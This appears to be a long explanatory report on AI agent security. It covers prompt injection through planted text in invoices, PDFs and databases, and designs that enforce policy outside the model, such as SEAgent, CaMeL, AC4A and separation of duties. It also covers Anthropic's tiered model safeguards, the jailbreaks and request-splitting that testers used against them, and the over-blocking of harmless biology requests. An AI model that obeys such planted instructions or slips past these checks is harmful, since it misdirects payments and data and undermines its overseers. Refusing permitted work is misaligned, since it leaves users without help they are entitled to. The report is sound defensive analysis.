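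Authenticating a caller at the start of a connection isn't enough if the server doesn't check who makes each later request. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 6,137 servers for this problem in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*. They describe servers that log in to a service once, store the result and use it for every later request, including requests from other agents. For example, if Maria logs in to a shared server in the morning, a colleague's agent could use her account in the afternoon. The researchers classed 46.4% of the servers as insecure because authorization was missing or because the server reused it in this way.

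The danger depends on where the server runs. If it runs on Maria's laptop and only her assistant can reach it, reusing her login may do no harm. About 85% of the projects had 50 or fewer stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, so many may have had few users. But of the 87 popular projects that Huang and colleagues examined separately, eight also had authentication flaws that could let attackers run commands on the server.

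The July 2026 revision makes it especially important for servers to check the caller on every request. It removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that has to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, now gives the agent an identifier to send back. Under the protocol's security guidance, a server must not accept this identifier as proof of identity. It should check that the identifier belongs to the user named in the verified token. Otherwise, anyone who guessed the identifier could use that user's cart.

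### The right server and scope, but perhaps the wrong request

If everyone follows the specification, an MCP server can confirm that a token is genuine, was issued for that server and has scopes that cover the operation. These checks don't cover whether the user wanted the operation, and the agent in the GitHub demonstration could have passed all of them.

In *After the identity fix*, an SC Media commentary, the engineer Nik Kale makes this point with the example of an agent asked to summarize a PDF. Instructions hidden in the document get the agent to change a customer's email address and request a password reset. Every credential is valid, but the user asked for neither action. Kale proposes that the software around the model record the user's request and the operation it calls for, sign the record and attach it to every tool call. The tool would refuse any operation that didn't match the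 record.

This works well when a request clearly implies one operation. A request for a summary gives no reason to change an email address, so the tool can refuse. It works less well when one tool can do many things. In the Supabase case, listing tickets, as the developer asked, and reading the private data both take a database query. The record would have to specify which tables the query may read, which brings back the problem of per-call authorization. Someone or something also has to translate the user's words into that record and, as with ScopeGate's policy, this shouldn't be done by a model that has read the planted text.

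The July 2026 revision helps somewhat but leaves the decision to developers. Each request now has the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the message. The gateway would still have to read the arguments to authorize individual calls.

Servers can also pause a call and ask the user to confirm it. Supabase plans to do this before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data. The 2025 demonstration would have triggered neither confirmation, because the agent read data and wrote it into a ticket. The server receives the answer through the agent's software, so confirmation works only if that software shows the question to a person rather than letting the model answer it.

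## Enforcement outside the model: four designs and what they cost

Suppose Maria asks her company's agent to read a supplier's invoice in her email and pay it. The agent needs permission to do both. But anyone can email her an invoice and use it to try to influence the payment. Researchers have proposed systems that control such tasks by putting ordinary software between the model and its tools. Four of them differ mainly in what the software examines: the route information took to reach a tool, the origin of each value, the resource a call affects, or the exact action that someone approved.

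### SEAgent: rules about where information has been

SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every agent regardless of the agent's instructions. The SEAgent paper, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the smallest set needed for the user's request. Software can't determine that set in advance, so SEAgent looks for risky routes between tools.

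It builds a graph of each round, which consists of a user's request and everything the agents do in response. Users, agents, tools and databases are the nodes, and an arrow shows that information passed from one to another. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or unfiltered. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies. One policy blocks a call if:

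- there is a path to it from an external tool with unfiltered output; and
- the call writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

The graph also covers requests between agents. In a demonstration by Ji and colleagues, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside developer. Hidden instructions in the search agent make it ask the household's smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent can't open the door itself, so it uses the lock agent as a confused deputy. SEAgent finds a path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool and blocks the call.

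SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' context after each round, because otherwise a web search in the morning could block an unrelated action in the afternoon. A model then picks out earlier messages that matter for the next request, and SEAgent adds their sources back to the graph.

The design relies on trustworthy tools and correct labels. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no policy, so if someone forgets to write a policy, the calls it should have blocked go through. ScopeGate refuses any tool its policy doesn't list.

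### CaMeL: values that carry their origin

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads Maria's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never reads the invoice. A quarantined model reads the invoice and extracts details such as the amount, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Developers can write policies that use these tags to allow or refuse each tool call.

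Text planted in the invoice can't add a step to the program, but it can change a value the program uses. Ji and colleagues showed this with a homeowner who asked an agent to give his daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access. A policy on where the ID could come from might have prevented this.

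CaMeL's security also depends on its interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even CaMeL's restricted form of Python has features that make information flow hard to analyse, and recommends a language designed for security.

The protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a third agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained planted instructions to email a copy to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated these instructions as data, but the coordinator included them in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions and sent the email.

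Multi-CaMeL, an extension by Peters-Gill and colleagues, separates what one agent passes to another into instructions and data. The second agent's privileged model receives only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instructions that depend on a tool's output. The data keeps its tags, so policies can still apply to it.

### Paying the invoice under two designs

In SEAgent, the company would probably label the email tool as external and unfiltered, and the payment tool as highly sensitive. The path from the email to the payment would match the policy above, so SEAgent would block the payment. It would also block payments for legitimate invoices. The company could instead set SEAgent to require Maria's approval, but she would have to check the account number herself. Alternatively, the company could add a more specific policy that allows payments to approved accounts, since SEAgent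 applies the most specific matching policy first.

In CaMeL, the privileged model might write a program with three steps:

1. Fetch the invoice.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the account number and amount.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

The invoice can't make the agent forward Maria's other emails, because the program has no such step. But the account number could be the attacker's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such systems, includes a similar case, in which an address taken from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted tag, or taint, wherever the program uses it. A rule from Nikolaou and colleagues would then refuse the payment:

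AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path through the program", so the program must never send money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL checks such rules before the program starts. If a path breaks a rule, the extension shows that path to the privileged model so that the model can rewrite the program.

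This rule would also block payment of a genuine invoice, because its account number is also tainted. To avoid this, Maria could name the supplier and the order in her request. The program could then take the account number from the company's supplier register and the amount from its order records, if the company trusts both sources. It would use the invoice only to check the amount. An attacker who altered the invoice could stop the payment but not redirect it.

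The invoice would still affect whether the payment happens. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis of CaMeL-style agents, finds that tags can't protect every program if they follow data but not the decisions based on it. CaMeL's strict mode tags these decisions too, but the rule against tainted payments might then block even this program.

### AC4A: the same permission for an API and a web page

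An agent might also pay through a website by clicking buttons instead of calling a tool. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system whose permissions cover both tool calls and website actions. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026.

For an API, the application's developer writes a function that works out which permissions a call needs from its arguments. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted for each action:

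Remaining = Need − Granted

AC4A allows a call only if the agent's permissions cover everything the call requests. If an agent with read access to June asks for June and July, AC4A refuses the call because July isn't covered. The user can see what was missing and decide whether to grant it.

For web pages, AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of the page to resources. It hides the parts the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page. Any part not linked to a resource stays visible, so an incomplete file can expose private information.

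AC4A trusts the applications, the people who write these functions and files, and the user who grants permissions, but not the agent. Permissions last until someone removes them, so a user who lets an agent change one calendar event could also be letting it later delete another event on the same day. AC4A also can't compare amounts, so a developer who wants to allow only purchases below $200 has to define them as a separate resource.

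### Separation of duties: approving the exact bytes

Many companies don't let the employee who requests a payment approve it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, applies this principle to agents that run commands on a computer, with four roles:

- The **planner** drafts an action.
- The **policy gate** allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
- The **executor** rechecks the gate's decision and runs the action.
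- The **auditor** reviews the log.

Suppose the agent writes a script to delete old invoices, and a person approves it. The gate records a digest of the script, a short code calculated from its exact bytes. Just before running the script, the executor calculates the digest again and stops if the two don't match. The executor also marks the approval as used, so the agent needs a new approval to run the script again.

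Jing added both protections after tests showed they were needed. An early version checked only the description of the action, so an agent could get one script approved and then swap in another. A later version let agents reuse approvals.

The gate can also accept requests in a fixed format, with an operation name and the full path of each file. Such a request is easier to check than a shell command, because there are many ways to write the same path in a command.

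The design depends on the agent being unable to alter the gate, its policy or the log, and on the judgement of whoever approves the action. If Maria approves a payment to a fraudulent account, the digest ensures only that the agent makes exactly that payment.

### What the tests measured

| Design | Attack success, without and with protection | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent (Ji and colleagues) | 39.1% to 0% | False alarms on 0–5.1% of harmless tasks, depending on the number of tools |
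| CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% to 0.2%, or 0.0% with multi-CaMeL | Task success 21.6 percentage points lower, or about 25 with multi-CaMeL |
| AC4A (Sharma and Grossman) | Not measured | Not measured |
| Separation of duties (Jing) | 98.3% to 7.7% | Refused 11.1% of harmless tasks |

These figures can't be used to rank the designs, because the tests differed in their attacks and models. Jing began with harmful commands, nearly all of which succeed if nothing stops them. The SEAgent and CaMeL tests began with planted text, which a model may ignore. Both used tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted theirs for several agents and tested different models. Without protection, GPT-4.1 followed the planted text in 36.1% of their trials and GPT-5.5 never did, so differences in attack success partly reflect the models.

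AC4A has only two demonstrations, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. In the booking, AC4A blocked the agent from reading June's calendar, booking a flight or seeing a credit card until the user granted each permission. This shows the checks can work on real websites such as Outlook and Expedia, but not how often they fail or how much they annoy users.

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous command, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults. The attack success rates cover the 117 disguised commands that could run. The four roles and the approval checks reduced the rate only to 30.8%. Adding an operating system sandbox, which limits the files a program can change, reduced it to 7.7%, so a company that copied the four roles without the sandbox shouldn't expect the lower rate.

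The 7.7% rate is also partly a prediction, because Jing used a model of how the sandbox should behave. To check the model, Jing ran 94 of the commands on the real system. Of the 66 that gave usable results, five (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates are close only by coincidence, because the model had also predicted five successes, but for five other commands. One of the commands that succeeded deleted a file outside the permitted folder, because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the disk volume that held that folder. In the model, a sandbox that blocked writing to a file also blocked deleting it.

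Jing's headline rate is conservative in one respect, because it counts an action as allowed whenever the gate would ask a person. By this standard, the full system with the sandbox also had a false-allow rate of 23.0%, which is a reason not to treat 7.7% as its overall failure rate.

The 11.1% false-denial rate comes from six refusals among 54 harmless tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 22%. The initial figure was 20.4%, but Jing found that five of the eleven refusals were errors in the sandbox model. The other six occurred because the gate allowed changes where the sandbox didn't. A company could probably avoid many such refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries.

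Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's 0% attack success rate and its low false-alarm rate on different sets of tasks. SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both after an agent had used Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would give attackers a way in. SEAgent's memory component also increased the time for short tasks from about two seconds to between three and six.

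CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed on a benchmark of 112 professional tasks. The drop was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any security policies, so their figures measure the effect of separating CaMeL's two models but not how often policies would block honest payments. For the same reason, their low attack rates don't show how well CaMeL would protect the account number on Maria's invoice.

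### How much useful work survives

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a proxy that handles every exchange between an agent and a service, measuring security and usefulness in the same trials. The proxy can remove part of a record instead of refusing the whole request. For example, it can show an agent an invoice's total but not the supplier's contact details. The researchers work at Redpanda, a data company that runs its own version of the proxy.

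The data's owner sets the most that any agent may do. An agent's developer can narrow these permissions but not extend them, and the proxy can't exceed what its own credential permits. In symbols:

what the agent can do ⊆ owner's limit ∩ credential's permissions

The researchers ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or the agent made a forbidden change. With only written rules in the prompt, agents failed in 57.6% of trials. With both the rules and the proxy, they failed in 0.2%.

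With the proxy, the share of requests that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. That drop alone is misleading, because many of the requests they had fulfilled without the proxy broke the rules. The share of trials that were both useful and safe rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, according to a model that judged the results. A second model found a similar improvement.

These percentages don't show how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which it would usually have to intervene. Only five of the 71 tasks should have passed through unchanged. The proxy was supposed to refuse another ten, but each refusal counted as an unfulfilled request.

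The trials also show why rules in a prompt are a weak substitute for enforcement outside the model. The rules reduced the share of answers that contained an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules. The reduction came mostly from agents leaving out data they could still see.

Even with the proxy, four answers contained a protected email address that the agent had worked out from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, an agent searched a hidden email field for different names and reported how many records matched. The proxy had hidden the addresses but not the number of matches. This fails the strict definition of separation because the answer still depended on the hidden data.

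### Who writes the policy

Each design enforces a policy that people still have to decide on. For SEAgent, someone has to label every tool. AC4A needs an accurate map of every API and web page, and a website redesign can make that map wrong. Millstone and colleagues' design needs a description of the data each tool returns. They cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers provided one.

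*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that wrote each access control policy in one attempt. Of the policies meant to forbid something, 62.5% were wrong. The model also left out the required condition in 60% of policies that depended on who owned a record and 44% of those that depended on its status. For example, a rule that employees may edit their own expense claims could become a rule that they may edit anyone's. Software can check that such a rule is valid code, but not that it matches what the company meant.

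A weak baseline would make the paper's more structured method look better. Small errors are also hard for people to notice. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a model that allows access to everything whose name begins with "project-" when the request covered only the files in "project-data". Policies written by people can also be hard to verify, according to the same 2025 paper.

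Another approach is to learn the policy from records of an agent's normal behaviour. *AgentGuardian* (2026) does this, but found that smaller models' planning mistakes got into the records and produced worse policies. If an agent regularly reads files it doesn't need, a policy learned from its behaviour may permanently allow those reads.

Having a model draft a policy for a person to review is much safer than letting the model grant permissions during a task. In one AC4A mode, a model proposes the missing permissions for the user to approve. In another, called YOLO, the model grants them automatically, and Sharma and Grossman warn that this mode isn't secure. An invoice that manipulates the model could get the agent permission to pay that invoice.

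*ToolGuardian* (2026) takes the reasonable middle position that models can help interpret a policy, but the policy itself should be explicit and open to testing and audit. ScopeGate doesn't allow models to contribute at all, which is safer but leaves more work for people. A company that uses a policy drafted by a model should at least test it with calls it should block, such as an employee editing a colleague's expense claim, and have a person choose those tests.

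### Ways around the check

Like ScopeGate, these systems can't control an action that doesn't pass through them. For example, an agent that finds the company's bank token in a file (ambient authority) could run a shell script that reads the invoice and pays it directly. SEAgent would detect at most one call to the shell, not a path from an email to a payment. CaMeL's interpreter couldn't tag the values inside the script. AC4A would have no rule for the request to the bank. Jing's gate could confirm that the script hadn't changed since its approval, but not that the payment was legitimate. Millstone and colleagues' proxy would never receive the request.

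A browser creates the same problem if Maria is already logged in to her bank. AC4A can hide parts of a page only in the browser it controls. If the agent can open another browser with Maria's saved session, it sees the whole page and can do whatever she can do there.

Jing found a path of this kind by accident. With the sandbox off, Jing tested commands on a copy of the system to protect the real one. Two commands still reached the real system through an administrative network share and deleted a protected file. Jing restored the file and excluded such commands from later runs.

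The company can close these paths by keeping the bank token in the gateway, as Millstone and colleagues do with their proxy's credentials, and having the bank accept payments only from the gateway. It can also run the agent in a sandbox with no saved logins and no direct connection to the bank. A script might still read the invoice, but it couldn't pay it.

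## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model offered with different safeguards

The bank in the last example can check a payment against a list of approved accounts. It is harder for a company that sells access to a language model to limit some of the model's abilities to certain customers, because the same question about a software flaw can come from someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safeguards in dangerous fields. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to organizations it had vetted.

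### What the two versions share

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the two models' abilities and risks. Fable 5 therefore has all of Mythos 5's abilities, and only the safeguards limit the public's use of them. At launch, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organizations that defend critical software.

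Fable 5's safety classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the development of frontier AI. They also look for distillation, in which someone uses Claude's answers to train another model. For cybersecurity, the check has two stages:

1. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic.
2. A separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

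In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to a fallback model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user about the switch. In the API, a blocked request fails by default and returns a reason, but developers can have a fallback model answer instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 can't do the reasoning that these high-risk requests need.

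This makes a fallback safer than a refusal. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so a persistent user may eventually get it to help. If the request falls back to Opus 4.8 instead, a user who persuades that model to help gets only what it can do.

### Different permissions for different fields

In September, Anthropic released version 5.1 of both models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version describes the same basic arrangement, but the permissions had become more detailed. They now depend on the task:

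| Task | Model that helps the public | Programme for vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in source code | Fable 5.1 | None needed |
| Finding flaws in compiled programs, or writing exploits | Opus 4.8 | Cyber Verification Program |
| Basic biology and medical questions | Fable 5.1, in most cases | None needed |
| Professional biology research | Opus 5 | Life Sciences Verification Program |

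Anthropic treats source code and compiled programs differently because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. It also has a category of prohibited uses, such as ransomware, that help attackers far more than defenders, and it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block all of them.

These permissions cover separate fields, so they can't be ranked as higher and lower tiers. A virologist in the life-sciences programme can use Mythos 5.1 for research, but all its other safeguards remain, so it still shouldn't write an exploit for her. A security tester in the cyber programme has the opposite permissions. Neither person's permissions include the other's. This limits the damage from a stolen account, because a thief who logs in as the virologist gets no extra help with hacking.

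When Anthropic launched version 5.1, its cyber programme covered only weaker models. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 and divided access into three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, each tier includes the company's most capable models, so the tiers seem to differ in what the classifiers block rather than in which models people can use. On the same page, Anthropic also calls Claude Opus 5.5 its most capable cyber model yet, so Mythos is no longer its top line for cyber work.

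Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly, without joining either programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. This gives defenders some of the benefit of the restricted model. But the tiers stay separate only if customers can't get the product to do other work, such as writing an exploit for a flaw it has found.

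Vetting also has weaknesses, as the April breach of Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, showed. OpenAI's vetted tiers for cyber work face similar problems.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with a different kind of safeguard for requests from people developing frontier AI. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using slightly altered weights. It would do this without switching to another model or telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

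Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers building equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but such a ban mainly restrains companies that follow the terms. Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced hidden interventions of this kind.

The hidden version lasted two days. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced it with a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model and rewritten the system card to match.

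Hiding a safeguard does have a security advantage. An attacker who sees a block knows that one approach has failed and can try another. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker may not realize that the answers have become worse.

Honest users don't notice a hidden safeguard either. If the classifier mistakes a university project for frontier AI development, the researchers may spend weeks looking for a fault in their own code, or publish a result that depends on bad advice. Because they don't know to complain, Anthropic is also less likely to learn about the mistake. A visible fallback still gives them a weaker model, but they know which model answered and can go elsewhere.

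### When the classifier fires, and when it misses

Mythos 5 outperforms Opus 4.8 by a wide margin on some tasks and a small one on others. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to turn known crashes in Firefox into working exploits. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In another test, a model received a general description of a known flaw and had to reproduce it. Mythos 5 succeeded in 83.8% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 78.1%. Falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore limits exploit writing much more than it limits the reproduction of known flaws.

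The separation also depends on the fallback model remaining weak at cyber tasks. In June, Anthropic planned to use its most recent Opus model as the fallback. By September, the most recent was Opus 5, which wrote working exploits in 52.4% of the Firefox trials, about six times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic moved biology requests to Opus 5 but kept Opus 4.8 for cyber requests. Had it followed its original plan, much of the difference between the public and restricted models would have disappeared even if every classifier had worked, although Opus 5 has its own safeguards.

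If the classifier misses a request, the request reaches the stronger model. Fable 5 may still refuse because of its training, but it has the ability to help.

The classifier may fire late. In an exploit-writing test with up to 300 turns per run, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. So the stronger model had worked on the task for some time before the switch, and the caller would keep whatever it had produced. Many of those turns may have been harmless preparation, such as reading code. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 is no more useful for cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, but it bases this on how consistently the classifiers fired and doesn't report separate cyber scores for Fable 5.

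The classifiers also screen only requests that go through Anthropic's systems, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic considers this a real danger in biology. It thinks a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

### How misses add up

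In the earlier example, a guard that misses 1% of forbidden requests gives an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't, so the actual chance can be lower or higher. Suppose the guard is a classifier that always misses one of 100 kinds of request and always catches the other 99. Its average miss rate is still 1%, but someone who sends one randomly chosen kind 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, because the result is the same each time. Attackers who learn from each block can do better than 63%. If an attacker's success rate is 1% for the first 50 attempts and 5% for the next 50, the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

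Account monitoring limits the number of attempts an attacker gets. If Anthropic suspended an account after five blocked requests, an attacker with a 1% success rate per request would have about a 5% chance of getting one through before losing the account. With 20 accounts, however, the attacker would have 100 attempts again, and the chance would return to 63%. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, reports that people who distil its models often use thousands of fake accounts. Monitoring therefore works best when new accounts are hard to get, or when the company can tell that several accounts belong to the same person.

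False alarms limit how strict monitoring can be. If the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of an honest security engineer's requests, she will reach five blocks after 100 requests on average. A company that suspended every account after five blocks would lose many of the defenders it wants to help. To avoid this, it would need to keep a record of blocked requests and look at what they have in common.

thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the June system card, notes that customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable. Anthropic later relaxed this requirement. Eligible companies can now use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until a new system is ready, in which they will store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This protects confidential work, but it also makes it harder for Anthropic to spot a pattern spread over several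 days or accounts. The classifiers can still check requests as they arrive.

Getting one answer past the safeguards also doesn't complete an attack. If an attack needed two answers, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, both would get through on a single try only 0.01% of the time. Here too, independence is a poor assumption, because a method that works once may work again. Anthropic is therefore most concerned about universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards for most or all tasks in a field.

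### What the testers found

Anthropic and outside testers attacked the cyber safeguards in several ways. Some of the tests in the two system cards used Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two successes, each on one task |
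| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs, June | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |

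The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got its first results within hours, while 100,000 attempts in the public bounty produced only two successes. The tests aren't directly comparable, because the institute counted answers to single questions and the bounty counted completed tasks. Bounty participants also couldn't use the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Even so, the results suggest that an attacker's skill and tools matter more than the number of attempts.

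The institute couldn't reliably get Fable 5 to complete long tasks in the time available, and Anthropic found no universal jailbreak in any of the tests. This supports Anthropic's claim that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult, at least for complete attacks. But the institute called its results interim and thought changes to its method might get Fable 5 to complete such tasks.

The automated attacker gives the clearest comparison between models because it attempted the same kind of task with each. It completed 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic considers the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. In a revised version of this test in September, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

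Trajectory Labs' September test exposed a different problem. In ten sessions, the testers divided a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow and the classifier is therefore not meant to block. They got a working exploit in four sessions, with help from a second, less capable model, and none in the other six.

Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but the test still shows why the definition of separation has to cover whole series of requests. To stop such a series, Anthropic would have to recognize the common purpose behind the requests or restrict more of the ordinary tasks. Lowering the classifier's miss rate wouldn't help, because the classifier didn't miss anything it was supposed to block.

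In another September test, the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask Fable 5.1 for information on 200 subjects that were either harmful or dual-use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. The attacker got useful information on two, both dual-use. This 1% success rate applies only to that attacker and those questions, so it doesn't measure how likely other attacks are to succeed.

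### What the safeguards cost honest users

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary then reaches only this harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

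The safeguards limited users most in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. thezvi called the range of blocked questions sometimes comically broad. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology questions sent to another model by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could then explain a patient's laboratory results, but it still sent questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules to Opus 5.

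The system cards' main figures for excessive caution are much lower than this history suggests. In June, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% in Anthropic's app. These figures measure refusals across 16 policy areas, so they are a poor guide to how often a biologist would get a weaker model. The September figures, 0% and 0.34%, are even less useful for this, because Anthropic ran those tests without the public version's extra safeguards.

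Anthropic expects users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets everyone use the model to find flaws in source code, so the classifier didn't necessarily become much better at telling honest users from attackers. The percentage also doesn't show how many interventions remain. An engineer who used to have ten a day would still have four.

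### The June export-control dispute

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. It acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

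Fortune (2026) reported that the directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because an address shows roughly where a person is, not what citizenship they hold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

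The government had in effect created a new access tier for US nationals, but Anthropic had no credential showing who belonged to it. Collecting passports in advance would take time and create a large store of sensitive documents. Without such a check, Anthropic could either let in people the directive excluded or shut out people it allowed.

The Amazon researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards, yet the directive also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. But if the government feared that foreigners could use the abilities the two models share, restricting only Fable 5 would have left them available to foreign nationals at partner organizations.

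Access returned in stages:

- **26 June:** The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 for users worldwide.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, because Anthropic knew which organizations had Mythos 5 but much less about the users of a public app. International partners still had to wait, and in September Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organizations.

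Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The figure applies only to that technique. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### Who was right about the bypass

The government worried that people could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for certain cyber tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. The firm describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce.

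Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It said the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that the safety margin happened to cover.

Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The UK AI Security Institute's early results are less reassuring, because its testers got answers to single questions about attacks within hours. Both assessments can be right, since safeguards can be unusually hard to break and still let a skilled attacker get useful answers.

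Anthropic's later decisions were also consistent with its view that finding flaws in source code is fairly safe. By September, it let anyone use Fable 5.1 for this, and its rules allowed the model, in some cases, to write an input that demonstrates a flaw. But Anthropic sets these rules itself, so they don't show that the government was wrong.

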